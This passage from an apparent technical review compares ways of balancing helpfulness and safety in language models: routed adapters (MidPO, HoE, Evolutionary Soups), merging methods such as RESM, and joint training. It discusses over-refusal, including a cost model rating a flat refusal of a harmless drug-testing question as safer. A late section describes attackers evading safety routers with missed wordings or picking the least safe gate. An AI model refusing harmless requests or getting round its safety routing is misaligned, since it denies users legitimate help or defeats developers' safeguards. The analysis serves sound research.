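Each adapter trains with a variant of DPO that subtracts a margin, m, from the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. The margin is the difference between the two answers' scores from a reward model for the adapter's objective. A larger margin makes training push the two answers' probabilities further apart. If the reward model scores the human-preferred answer lower, m is zero. When Qi and colleagues trained the adapters with plain DPO instead, the finished system's win rates on one test set fell by 8 points for safety and 10 for helpfulness.

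The router has two gates in each of the model's 32 layers, and the layer's output is

W₀x + gₛBₛAₛx + gₕBₕAₕx

where gₛ = σ(Rₛ(x)) and gₕ = σ(Rₕ(x)) are the gates for safety and helpfulness. The functions Rₛ and Rₕ turn the layer's input into a single number for each token, and the sigmoid σ keeps each gate between 0 and 1. Unlike the shares in a soup, the gates don't have to sum to 1, so both adapters can act at nearly full strength on the same token.

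To train the gates, Qi and colleagues needed labels that combined helpfulness and safety. They started with the helpfulness rankings in PKU-SafeRLHF. If the cost model rated the more helpful answer as safe, they kept the ranking, and otherwise they reversed it. This rule ignores the safety of the other answer, so when both are unsafe, the gates learn to prefer the less helpful one.

The router's loss is the DPO loss on these pairs plus two penalties:

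L = L_DPO + |gₛ| + |1 − gₕ|

The penalties push the safety gate towards 0 and the helpfulness gate towards 1, so the router favours the helpfulness adapter by default and learns to activate the safety adapter only where the preference data outweigh the penalty. After training, the router gave the safety adapter more weight on unsafe questions and the helpfulness adapter more weight on safe ones.

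The router has 722 million parameters, 10.7% as many as the base model and about 47 times as many as the two adapters combined. The published formula for each gate multiplies the input by three matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. If the code matches the formula, a developer could multiply these matrices together after training and store only the result, a vector of 11,008 numbers per gate, or about 0.7 million numbers in total.

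### Was MidPO better than a fixed merge?

Qi and colleagues compared MidPO with two jointly trained models: the published Safe RLHF model and MODPO, which adds a safety margin to DPO on helpfulness data. The table shows win rates against Alpaca-7B, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 57.4% | 51.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 74.4% | 54.6% |
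| MidPO | 80.8% | 61.9% |

When reward models scored the answers, MidPO's lead over Safe RLHF grew from about 6 points to 7.5 on safety and from about 7 points to 16 on helpfulness. These scores are weaker evidence because the same reward models had set the margins for the adapters, and the cost model had also relabelled the router's data. Two of the three test sets contained only harmful prompts, so the averages are also a poor measure of over-refusal.

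The paper also reports a human evaluation on 100 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF. All six win rates are identical, to one decimal place, to those the language model DeepSeek-V3 gave on a different dataset. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the human figures shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Qi and colleagues tested a fixed merge of the same two adapters. The next table gives reward-model win rates on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 questions that a responsible model should decline.

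| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety adapter alone | 85.1% | 34.9% |
| Helpfulness adapter alone | 63.1% | 76.0% |
| Fixed merge, half of each | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| One model trained on the router's data | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| MidPO | 88.7% | 70.3% |

MidPO's router beat the fixed merge by 19 points on safety and 14 on helpfulness. But Qi and colleagues tried only one fixed merge, with both coefficients set to 0.5. This halves the strength of each adapter, while MidPO's gates can leave both near full strength. A merge with larger coefficients might have done much better.

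The router also had a round of training that the fixed merge lacked. A single model that Qi and colleagues trained with DPO on the relabelled pairs, without a router, came within about 4 points of MidPO on safety and 3 on helpfulness. Much of MidPO's advantage over the fixed merge may therefore come from training on labels that combine the two objectives.

### HoE: routers for different preferences

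MidPO learns one balance between safety and helpfulness. HoE (hierarchical mixture of experts) also lets each user choose a balance. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, build it as follows:

1. Take existing models that developers have fine-tuned for one objective each, and subtract the base model's weights to get an update for each objective.
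2. Use SVD to compress each update into a LoRA adapter.
3. Merge the updates for a few chosen preference weights, such as equal thirds, and compress the results into additional adapters.
4. Add a few routers, each for its own preference weights. Every router is a linear layer in each block of the model, and PPO trains it while the adapters stay frozen.
5. For each user, find the adapters and routers with the closest preference weights, and combine them to match the user's.

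Suppose there are adapters for helpfulness alone, safety alone and an equal mix, and a user wants weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The two closest adapters are the equal mix and the helpfulness adapter. Combining them with shares of 0.6 for the equal mix and 0.4 for the helpfulness adapter matches the user's weights, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. But the two closest adapters can both fall on the same side of the user's weights. If there were also an adapter with a helpfulness weight of 0.6, the two closest would have helpfulness weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and no average of those reaches 0.7.

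The routers then adapt these shares to the text. For an input x, router i produces a list of adapter shares, ηᵢ(x). The final list is w₁η₁(x) + w₂η₂(x) + … , where wᵢ is the share that the user's weights give router i. In one example, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy make-up makes her look like a clown. The helpfulness adapter dominates at the start of the reply, "Maybe you could say something like". The harmlessness and humour adapters have more influence on the suggestion itself, "I think you look beautiful without makeup."

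Li and colleagues train the routers on the worst-performing objective, as in Tchebyshev utility, because training on a weighted sum often drifted towards one objective or collapsed. Extracting the adapters requires no training, but suitable models must already exist. The first version of the paper, *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges this limit and warns that merging and SVD compression may fail for some objectives. The extracted adapters are also large. Li and colleagues recommend rank 256, although rank 128 was enough for assistant tasks.

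Their tests on Llama 3.1 8B include a comparison of the same four adapters with and without routers, which shows the effect of the routers. The table gives reward-model scores for pairs of objectives, and higher scores are better. Psoups and HelpSteer2 are sets of prompts that none of the models had trained on.

| Objectives and prompts | Base model | Rewarded soup | HoE adapters, no routers | HoE adapters, three routers |
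|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Psoups | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, HelpSteer2 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Harmlessness and humour, Psoups | −0.07 | 0.49 | 1.70 | 1.86 |
| Harmlessness and humour, HelpSteer2 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 1.48 | 1.64 |

The evidence for HoE is weak on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two objectives that matter most here. Routers improved every score, but these two by only 0.04, and HoE's large gains are on humour. On HelpSteer2, a plain rewarded soup and the six other methods in the comparison all balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than HoE did. Kong and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, also found HoE slightly behind a rewarded soup in linear utility on all three of their tasks.

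### Evolutionary Soups: searching for gates

Kong and colleagues trained the router with an evolutionary search instead of with gradients. Their adapters, trained with PPO on LLaMA-2-7B, have rank 64 and change all three matrices in each feed-forward block. The router is a small network that takes each layer's hidden state as input and sets the adapters' shares for that layer. The shares sum to 1, and any of them can be exactly zero. According to the paper's formula, the system blends the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks, so even with constant shares, the result would differ slightly from merging the adapters.

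The search works on a population of gates:

1. Create 20 gates with random weights, or 40 for three objectives.
2. Make new gates by combining the weights of two existing ones and adding random noise.
3. Generate answers to a fresh sample of prompts with every gate, and score them with a reward model for each objective.
4. Discard the dominated gates. From the rest, keep the one that adds the most hypervolume, then the one that adds the most to that, and so on until the population is full.
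5. Return to step 2.

In the earlier example with models A to D, step 4 would keep B first because it covers the largest area, 0.25. A and C would each add 0.08, and D would add nothing. The rule therefore favours gates that extend the front rather than near-copies of good ones.

The search produces a set of gates with different trade-offs, and the developer picks the one with the highest utility for each user. The gates themselves don't take the user's preferences as input.

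The table gives average utilities over 11 sets of preference weights for the Beaver task and 21 for the Assistant task, which balances harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. Higher linear utility and lower Tchebyshev utility are better.

| Method | Beaver, linear | Beaver, Tchebyshev | Assistant, linear | Assistant, Tchebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 0.750 | 0.190 | 0.701 | 0.169 |
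| HoE | 0.743 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.179 |
| MORLHF | 0.709 | 0.236 | 0.746 | 0.165 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.135 | 0.732 | 0.149 |

Evolutionary Soups had the best scores on Beaver. On Assistant, MORLHF had higher linear utility than Evolutionary Soups, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the limits of frozen adapters. On the third task, news summaries, Evolutionary Soups scored 0.730, compared with 0.665 for the rewarded soup and 0.659 for MORLHF.

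The Beaver average is poor evidence that routing beats joint training, because the MORLHF result looks too low. With all the weight on safety, MORLHF trains on the safety reward alone, as the safety adapter does, so the two should score about the same. Yet MORLHF scored 0.651 and the safety adapter 0.960. Kong and colleagues ran MORLHF only once for each set of weights, and at least this run seems to have gone badly. Over the eight settings that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3 or more, MORLHF averaged 0.749 and Evolutionary Soups 0.740.

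The comparison with rewarded soups has a different problem, because Kong and colleagues chose the best gate from the evolved set for each set of preference weights but used only the soup mixture with λ = μ. At a safety weight of 0.6, that mixture scored 0.555. The safety adapter alone would have scored at least 0.6 × 0.960 = 0.576, even with a helpfulness score of zero. Each soup's helpfulness and safety scores can be roughly estimated from the two utilities. Based on those estimates, using the best of the 11 mixtures for each user would raise the soup's average linear utility from 0.750 to about 0.765, closing more than half of the gap.

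Some of routing's advantage seems real. At equal preference weights, Evolutionary Soups scored 0.613 and the soup scored 0.517, and a better choice among the soup's mixtures would raise its score by only about 0.01. Routing helped most when the user wanted a balance. At the extremes, where the mix relies almost entirely on one adapter, the two methods scored almost the same.

### Which part of the router helps

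Kong and colleagues tested variants of their method on the Beaver task, with two base models. Higher is better in every column.

| Version | LLaMA-2-7B, linear utility | LLaMA-2-7B, hypervolume | Qwen2-7B, linear utility | Qwen2-7B, hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.776 | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.888 |
| Standard selection rule instead of hypervolume | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.802 | 0.879 |
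| Same shares in every layer | 0.750 | 0.654 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
| Gradient descent | 0.743 | 0.603 | 0.797 | 0.846 |

On LLaMA, the router appears to need separate shares for each layer to beat a rewarded soup on linear utility. A version that chose shares from the prompt but used the same ones in every layer had no higher linear utility than the soup, though it improved Tchebyshev utility from the soup's 0.190 to 0.164. On Qwen, separate shares for each layer made almost no difference to linear utility. The benefit therefore depends on the base model, and two models aren't enough to predict when it will appear.

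The comparison omits a useful variant in which the shares differ between layers but don't depend on the prompt. If that variant did nearly as well, a developer could get most of the benefit from a better merge, without a router. The gradient-descent row doesn't isolate the value of evolution, because Kong and colleagues took those figures from their HoE runs, and HoE differs in other ways too.

The full method and the rewarded soup were each run with three seeds, and the other methods in the main comparison with one. The full method's linear utility varied by only about 0.001 across seeds, but the variation of the other methods is unknown.

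All these scores come from the reward models that guided the search, and a search that uses the cost model's safety score can reward over-refusal. For the harmless question "Do you know much about drug testing?", the gate with the highest safety score produced a flat refusal. The cost model's normalised safety score was 0.81 for this refusal and 0.75 for an informative answer. When Kong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge the two replies, it rated both as completely harmless, but gave the refusal 0.10 for helpfulness and the informative answer 0.88.

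### Adapters for specific harms

A router can also act after the model has written an answer. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, trained six adapters to rewrite harmful answers. Five deal with profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour and violence, and the sixth covers general harm. Another adapter serves as the router. It reads the finished answer and picks one of the six to rewrite it, rather than a mix. It can also pick "no harm", in which case the user gets the original answer.

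With ordinary LoRA, running the router and then the correction would be slow in long conversations. A language model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the text it has already read so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. A LoRA adapter changes these results, so the model has to reprocess the whole conversation for the router and again for the correction. Campbell and colleagues used Activated LoRA, which changes the weights only for tokens after a trigger phrase, so both adapters can reuse the stored results for the earlier text. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM, the delay before the first new token stayed constant as the conversation grew, but it increased with ordinary LoRA.

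The router's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was above 80% on three datasets. A larger model, Granite Guardian, supplied the labels, so the score measures agreement with that model, not with people.

The corrections are less impressive. On the SafeRLHF data, a judge preferred the 2-billion-parameter system's answer to the original harmful one in 91.3% of cases, averaged over the six types of harm. When Campbell and colleagues tested the adapters individually, without the router, the figure was 98.7%. Routing errors probably explain much of the difference, because when the router mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the system returns it unchanged and the judge can't prefer it to the original. A second judge found a smaller gap (90.7% with the router and 93.8% without). With the first judge, the same Granite model also reached 98.7% when it had no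 adapters and was only prompted to correct the answer, so the adapters seem to add little to what the base model could already do.

With this design, a developer can add or remove a harm adapter by retraining only the router. But each answer gets only one correction, so a reply that is both violent and biased may keep one of its faults.

### Memory, time and training

A model with a router needs more memory and time than a merged model. Each adapter's share changes with the text, so a developer can't add the adapters' updates to the weights in advance.

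| System | Extra memory | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed merge | None | None |
| MidPO | Two small adapters and a router of 722 million parameters | 2.55 seconds, against 2.06 for Safe RLHF |
| HoE, three objectives | About 0.9 billion parameters | About 23% |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.19 GB per adapter and about 2 MB per gate | Not measured, but grows with the number of adapters |
| Harm adapters | Seven adapters | One classification, plus a second answer if the first is harmful |

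Memory is rarely a reason to avoid a router. LLaMA-2-7B takes about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, and two of Kong and colleagues' adapters add less than 0.4 GB. A slowdown of about a quarter is more noticeable, but running a separate full model for each objective is far slower. Li and colleagues found that doing so for three objectives took 3.1 times the normal time. A system with harm adapters can't display text as the model writes it, because it has to check the finished answer first.

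Training the router can take longer than training the adapters. Qi and colleagues needed about an hour for each adapter and eight for the router. Kong and colleagues spent 55 GPU hours on Beaver, with 25 for the adapters and 30 for the search. That was about half of the 115 that MORLHF took for 11 sets of weights. For a developer who wants only one balance, a single MORLHF run would take about 15 GPU hours, including the initial fine-tuning.

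### When the router misses a harmful request

A fixed merge gives the safety adapter some influence on every request. A router can remove that influence entirely, which is useful for harmless questions but dangerous if the router misclassifies a harmful request as harmless.

Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests with the safety adapter at full strength, 40% with only the helpfulness adapter, and 85% with a fixed merge. If a router recognises 90% of dangerous requests and sends them to the safety adapter, and sends the rest to the helpfulness adapter, the model refuses 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, which is better than the merge. If the router recognises only 80%, the rate is 84%, slightly worse than the merge. An attacker who finds a wording that the router misses can keep using it, which lowers the refusal rate for those requests to 40%.

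Requests near the border between safe and unsafe are hard for routers. Li and colleagues used an over-refusal benchmark to test LoRAMoE, an earlier design that trains the adapters and the router together. Its router failed to distinguish attempts to provoke harmful answers from less harmful prompts. HoE did better after they added a router specifically for helpfulness and safety, but they don't report how often it still chose wrongly.

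None of these studies tested attacks designed to fool the router. Kong and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantees cover only prompts like those in training. They also warn that anyone who has the adapters and the evolved gates can choose the least safe gate. In their hacking example, choosing that gate turned a refusal into operational advice.

Campbell and colleagues' harm adapters are less vulnerable to disguised requests because their router examines the answer, where harmful content may be easier to recognise. But if the router misses the harm, no safety adapter acts on the answer.

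A developer could limit the damage by setting a minimum share for the safety adapter. In MidPO, for example, replacing gₛ with 0.3 + 0.7gₛ would keep at least 30% of the adapter's strength on every token. This would probably bring back some over-refusal. The right minimum would depend on how many refusals the model keeps at that strength.

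## Merged models against one model trained on everything

The simplest alternative to merging or routing adapters is to train one model on all the preference data together. Yang and colleagues tested three ways of mixing the data against 13 ways of merging models. They trained every weight of each model with DPO, so their results don't apply directly to LoRA adapters.

### The benchmark

Yang and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, both already trained to follow instructions. They sorted ten public preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For the merges, they trained one model on each group and combined the five.

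For joint training, they adjusted the data in one of three ways and then trained a single model on the result:

- The heuristic mix fixes the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data. Of the three ratios they tried, 1 to 10 usually worked best.
- ArmoRM is a reward model that scores answers on several criteria, and the researchers used its scores to select data.
- Hummer measures how far preference datasets conflict with each other. The researchers used it to keep the conflict below 20%.

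The main measure is the normalised gain, which is the percentage change from the starting model's score, averaged over the three objectives.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic mix | +3.85% | +0.18% |
| ArmoRM mix | +7.68% | +1.21% |
| Hummer mix | +10.16% | +1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | +9.60% | −0.16% |
| TIES | +0.49% | +0.99% |
| DELLA with TIES | +11.10% | +0.69% |
| TSVM | +13.00% | +2.45% |
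| RESM | +14.97% | +3.36% |

Only TSVM and RESM, the researchers' own method, beat the best data mix on both Llama and Mistral. Most merging methods did worse than Hummer on each model. Their ranking also changed a lot between the two, so a good score on Llama did not reliably predict a good score on Mistral.

The Hummer figure for Llama seems too high. Its harmlessness score should be 71.1, the average of 92.10 and 50.11, but the published table gives 73.2. Correcting this lowers Hummer's gain to about 9%, slightly below the soup's. The error made joint training look better, so it doesn't explain RESM's lead.

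### What RESM adds to TSVM

RESM (reweighting-enhanced task singular merging) is TSVM, the method that makes overlapping components orthogonal, with two changes.

The first sets each model's share separately in every layer. For each row of an update, RESM calculates the mean and standard deviation of the entries' absolute sizes. It keeps only the entries more than three standard deviations above the mean and adds up their sizes across the layer. If Oᵢ is that total for model i, the model's share is

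αᵢ = Oᵢ / (O₁ + … + O_N)

RESM multiplies the strengths of the model's components by αᵢ. The idea is that the few large changes carry what a model learned, while the many small ones are mostly noise from inconsistent preference labels. If the outliers add up to 6 for a helpfulness model and 2 for a safety model, their shares in that layer are 0.75 and 0.25. The paper's appendix states that larger outliers reduce a model's share, but under the formula they increase it. A safety update made up of small changes would therefore lose influence.

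The second change sets how many components to keep in each layer:

k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω)

Here d is the size of the layer's matrix and Ω is the proportion of entries smaller than 0.1, averaged over the models. A layer with d = 4,096 keeps between 819 and 3,276 components, but in practice the number may hardly vary. The work on DARE found that entries in fine-tuned updates are often below 0.002, so nearly all of them would fall under the 0.1 threshold and every layer would keep about 80% of its components.

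On Llama, the gain was 13.60% with only the new rank rule, 13.71% with only the new shares and 14.97% with both. The rank rule would usually have no effect on LoRA adapters, because it would keep all of their few components. RESM's lead may not hold for LoRA adapters, since TSVM helped them much less than it helped fully fine-tuned models.

### What the normalised gain measures

The harmlessness score averages two benchmarks. Salad-Bench gives the percentage of answers that a judge model considers safe. OR-Bench tests over-refusal with harmless requests that a cautious model tends to refuse, and a higher score means fewer wrong refusals. The next table shows the two scores separately for Llama.

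| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Hummer mix | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Rewarded soup | 59.93 | 57.55 | 90.86 | 50.08 |
| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 |

RESM made Llama slightly less safe, raising its share of unsafe answers from 8.8% to 10.1%. Llama's score on OR-Bench, which tests for wrong refusals, rose by 42 points, and that accounts for about 12 of the 15 percentage points in RESM's normalised gain. Fewer wrong refusals are a benefit, and many developers would accept a small loss of safety for them. But the gain is mostly in helpfulness, and the benchmark counts it as harmlessness.

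If harmlessness were measured only by Salad-Bench, the normalised gains on Llama would be 3.1% for the soup, 2.9% for RESM, 2.5% for Hummer and 1.3% for TSVM. These differences are small and depend mostly on honesty, which Yang and colleagues measured with only 500 prompts, so RESM's 2.6-point lead over Hummer on honesty amounts to 13 answers.

Helpfulness has little effect on the overall score, which averages eight benchmarks. MT-Bench, which measures helpfulness, rates conversations from 1 to 10, while the other seven benchmarks use a scale of 0 to 100. A full point on MT-Bench therefore raises the average by only 0.125. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Hummer was more helpful than RESM on Llama.

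The Mistral results are better evidence for merging, although the gains are smaller. RESM raised Salad-Bench from 78.07 to 84.25 and OR-Bench from 74.68 to 80.25, so the model became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Hummer reached 81.85 and 75.28. Both methods slightly reduced honesty.

### Training one model in stages

Yang and colleagues also trained single models on one group of data after another. On Llama, this competed with merging better than any of the data mixes did. After training on helpfulness with honesty and then on helpfulness with harmlessness, the Llama model had a normalised gain of 13.00%, the same as TSVM. It scored 90.55 on Salad-Bench and 77.95 on OR-Bench, so it was safer and less prone to over-refusal than RESM.

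The model's honesty score, however, fell to 52.20, below that of the original Llama, and its score on one coding benchmark fell from 58.99 to 51.59. A third stage, on helpfulness data alone, recovered part of the coding loss but lowered the OR-Bench score to 71.61. Training in stages did badly on Mistral, with a normalised gain of −1.09% after two stages and +0.35% after three. A developer who cares mainly about safety and refusals might still prefer training in stages on Llama, but would have to check for lost skills after every stage.

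### Why joint training can leave an objective behind

Joint training doesn't guarantee that every objective improves, even when a model exists that does well on all of them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, studied what they call cross-objective interference, in which some rewards rise during training while another falls.

Their explanation starts from a single step of reinforcement learning on a combined score s. With a small step size η and a KL penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(ηs). The average reward for objective i then changes by approximately

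η · E[ Cov(rᵢ, s) ]

The covariance is positive if the answers with high combined scores also tend to score well on objective i, and the objective then improves. If the covariance is negative, the objective gets worse. For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into one part per reward:

Cov(rᵢ, s) = μ₁Cov(rᵢ, r₁) + … + μ_NCov(rᵢ, r_N)

A model can improve less on an objective if the reward for that objective varies little between answers, or if it tends to be low when a reward that is easier to earn is high.

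Suppose a model answers the question about hacking a computer network with operational advice half the time and a bare refusal half the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.605. With preference weights of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, the advice has a combined score of 0.472 and the refusal 0.594, so training favours the refusal and average helpfulness falls towards 0.30. The constructive refusal would have a combined score of 0.704 and is more helpful than the initial average, but training can't reinforce it if the model never writes it.

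A separately trained helpfulness adapter avoids this problem during training because its score contains only one reward. Merging it with the safety adapter can bring the problem back, and the merged model may not produce constructive refusals either.

### How often joint training fails

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing methods of joint training and one of their own. Five of the existing methods combine rewards, using a fixed weighted sum or weights that change during training, and the other four combine the gradients for each objective. Three small models had to solve school and competition maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. Eighteen of those runs used Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the fixed weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B.

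Training a model on several rewards at once could make it much worse at one of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.5% accuracy when Lu and Jiang trained it on accuracy alone, but 35.9% when they trained it on all three rewards with equal weights. In a test on news summaries, the model learned to write about four tokens instead of 44, and its coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 74% to 51% on an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, but Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives.

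Covariance explains only part of this. It correctly identified helpfulness as the weak objective in a test of instruction following, but in the maths test, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance was positive on nearly every prompt. The formula predicts only the next small step, and errors can build up over hundreds of steps. Lu and Jiang suggest that some models also get stuck near poor solutions that satisfy the easy objectives, which would explain why the choice of model matters so much.

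Separate training also risks making a model extreme. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only to be concise, it wrote answers of about two tokens and solved no problems. A model soup would have to average that model with the accurate one. A safety adapter could become similarly extreme if bare refusals can satisfy its reward.

The study provides little direct evidence about helpfulness and safety. Lu and Jiang included prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, but they measured helpfulness by word count and harmlessness with a classifier for toxic language. The model already scored 0.999 on harmlessness before training, so the test could hardly have shown a conflict.

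### COVER: raising the weight of a neglected objective

Lu and Jiang's repair, COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting), adjusts the weights during training:

1. For each prompt, measure the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly the training step favours each answer.
2. Average the result over the batch and smooth it over time, which gives c̄ᵢ for objective i.
3. If c̄ᵢ is below a chosen target cᵢ*, raise the objective's weight. Otherwise, leave it unchanged.

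The update is

log μᵢ ← log μᵢ + κ · max(0, cᵢ* − c̄ᵢ)

where κ sets the speed. No weight ever falls, but an objective's share of the total shrinks when another weight rises.

With the highest target tested on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74% and final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Lower targets, up to 0.15, made no clear difference. COVER didn't prevent the collapse in the summary test, because coverage fell faster than its weight could rise. On Qwen2.5-7B, only one of four targets reliably reduced the loss.

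Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective but somewhat worsens performance on another. A developer with a soup can make a similar trade-off by changing λ after training, without guessing a target in advance.

### MODPO: joint training without reinforcement learning

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), one of the jointly trained rivals in the MidPO tests, comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. It aims at the same solution as MORLHF but uses a loss like DPO's. For the best model under given preference weights, DPO's formula for the reward becomes

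μₕrₕ(x, y) + μₛrₛ(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where h stands for helpfulness and s for safety. Zhou and colleagues solve this for rₕ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs with helpfulness labels. Z(x) cancels, as in DPO, which leaves

L(π) = −E[ log σ( (β/μₕ)(log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]) − (μₛ/μₕ)(rₛ(x, y⁺) − rₛ(x, y⁻)) ) ]

The last part is a safety margin. Suppose the weights are equal and training has just begun, so the log ratios are zero. If the more helpful answer scores 2 points lower on safety, the expression inside σ is 2 and the loss is already low. If it scores 2 points higher, the expression is −2, and training pushes the model towards that answer about seven times as hard. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the more helpful answer is also safer.

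In the main version of MODPO, the safety score comes from a model that Zhou and colleagues first trained with DPO on harmlessness labels. They used LoRA throughout, so this method, like a soup, starts by training a safety adapter. It then uses that adapter to guide the helpfulness training instead of merging it with a separate helpfulness adapter.

Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with soups of DPO-trained models on Alpaca-7B, using 10,000 examples from the BeaverTails safety dataset and six sets of preference weights. MODPO gave a better Pareto front than the soups at both values of β they tried. The two methods should give the same model when all the weight is on one objective, since MODPO's loss reduces to DPO when only helpfulness counts, and the safety model is used as is when only safety counts. MODPO's advantage must therefore come from the models in between, where averaging is most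 likely to perform worse.

MODPO also beat a simpler form of joint training, which applied DPO to both datasets together and weighted the two losses. Zhou and colleagues suspect that learning from two sets of noisy, conflicting labels at once is harder than learning from one set with a margin. So MODPO's advantage over soups doesn't show that every joint method would beat them.

In the comparison with soups, two reward models relabelled the data and then scored the finished systems. This removes disagreement between the labels and the test, but also much of the noise in human preferences. Zhou and colleagues also trained on human labels and used GPT models as judges, but in that experiment they compared MODPO only with MORLHF. The prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so they don't measure over-refusal on ordinary questions.

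MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for MORLHF. Six models would take about 24 hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. A soup needs only the two endpoint models, which would take roughly 8 hours because a DPO run takes about as long as a MODPO run. For a single known balance, MODPO also needs only two runs.

### What a fair comparison needs

These studies' results differ partly because the two approaches had different resources. A fair test would give both approaches the same data and training compute, tune them equally, repeat the training with several seeds and compare their full Pareto fronts. No study described so far does all of this for helpfulness and safety.

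| Study | Training compared | Repeated training runs | Whole fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, text summaries | Two runs for a soup, one per set of weights for MORLHF | None for language | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, safety | Two runs for a soup, six for MODPO | None reported | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Five separate models against one, from the same ten datasets | None reported | No |
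| Evolutionary Soups | One run per adapter, 11 for MORLHF on each pair | Three for soups, one for MORLHF | Yes |

There are two reasonable ways to match compute when comparing merged models with jointly trained ones. One is to give each side the same total training, for example two adapters against two joint models, which is the relevant comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. The other is to give each side the same number of finished models, each with a different trade-off between helpfulness and safety. This favours joint training, which gets many more training runs, and it shows how much quality is lost by merging.

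Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) made one of the more closely matched comparisons, though not on safety, in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on example answers in maths, code and instruction following, for three epochs (passes through the data) with every method. An equal merge of three specialist models averaged 34.1, and one model trained on an equal mix of the data averaged 33.4. The merge was better at maths and code, and the single model was better at following instructions. Each training set in their main experiments had 10,000 examples. If that was also true here, the three specialists together were trained on three times as much data as the single model.

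The paper's own method trains each specialist mostly on one skill, with some data from the others, and then merges the specialists. It averaged 37.5. Bone soups mix rewards in a similar way. A developer can therefore combine joint training with merging.

Yang and colleagues tried eight combinations of β and learning rate for their separate models and kept the best for each group of data, but they don't describe a similar search for the data mixes. A comparison should also tune the weights for both methods. Studies usually search over λ when making a soup, while several run joint training only once, at equal weights. Lu and Jiang's results show that equal weights can be a poor choice, since accuracy improved when its share was much larger.

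The results of joint training can vary greatly between runs. With equal weights, Lu and Jiang's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.9% accuracy over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points. A single run could have made joint training look either good or useless. This especially matters for Evolutionary Soups, where one MORLHF run seems to have gone badly. Kim and colleagues report the spread over three evaluations in their main tests, but repeated evaluations of the same model don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

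*Merge and Guide* (2025) distinguishes between merging models for different tasks, where one good model may be enough, and merging for conflicting objectives, where developers need a range of trade-offs. A single score can hide which objective a method favors. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama, the Hummer mix and the rewarded soup had almost the same OR-Bench score, so their safety scores are directly comparable. Hummer gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the Salad-Bench prompts and the soup to 9.1%. RESM gave more unsafe answers but far fewer wrong refusals. Without results across each method's full range of trade-offs, it is unclear whether Hummer or the soup could have reached the same balance.

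## Merged adapters against one adjustable model and against mixing outputs

Merging separately trained adapters lets a developer change the balance between helpfulness and safety after training, whereas a model trained jointly for one balance keeps it. A developer can also get an adjustable trade-off by training one model that takes the preference weights as an input, or by keeping separate models and combining their predictions during generation. Neither method averages the parameters of separately trained models.

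### Target rewards in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, trained a single model on answers labelled with their own reward scores. The method has four steps:

1. Score every answer in the dataset with one reward model per objective, and normalise the scores.
2. Add the scores to the prompt, and fine-tune the model to write the answer that earned them.
3. Have the model write new answers to prompts that request high scores. Discard those below a threshold on every reward, and fine-tune again on the rest, together with the best of the original data.
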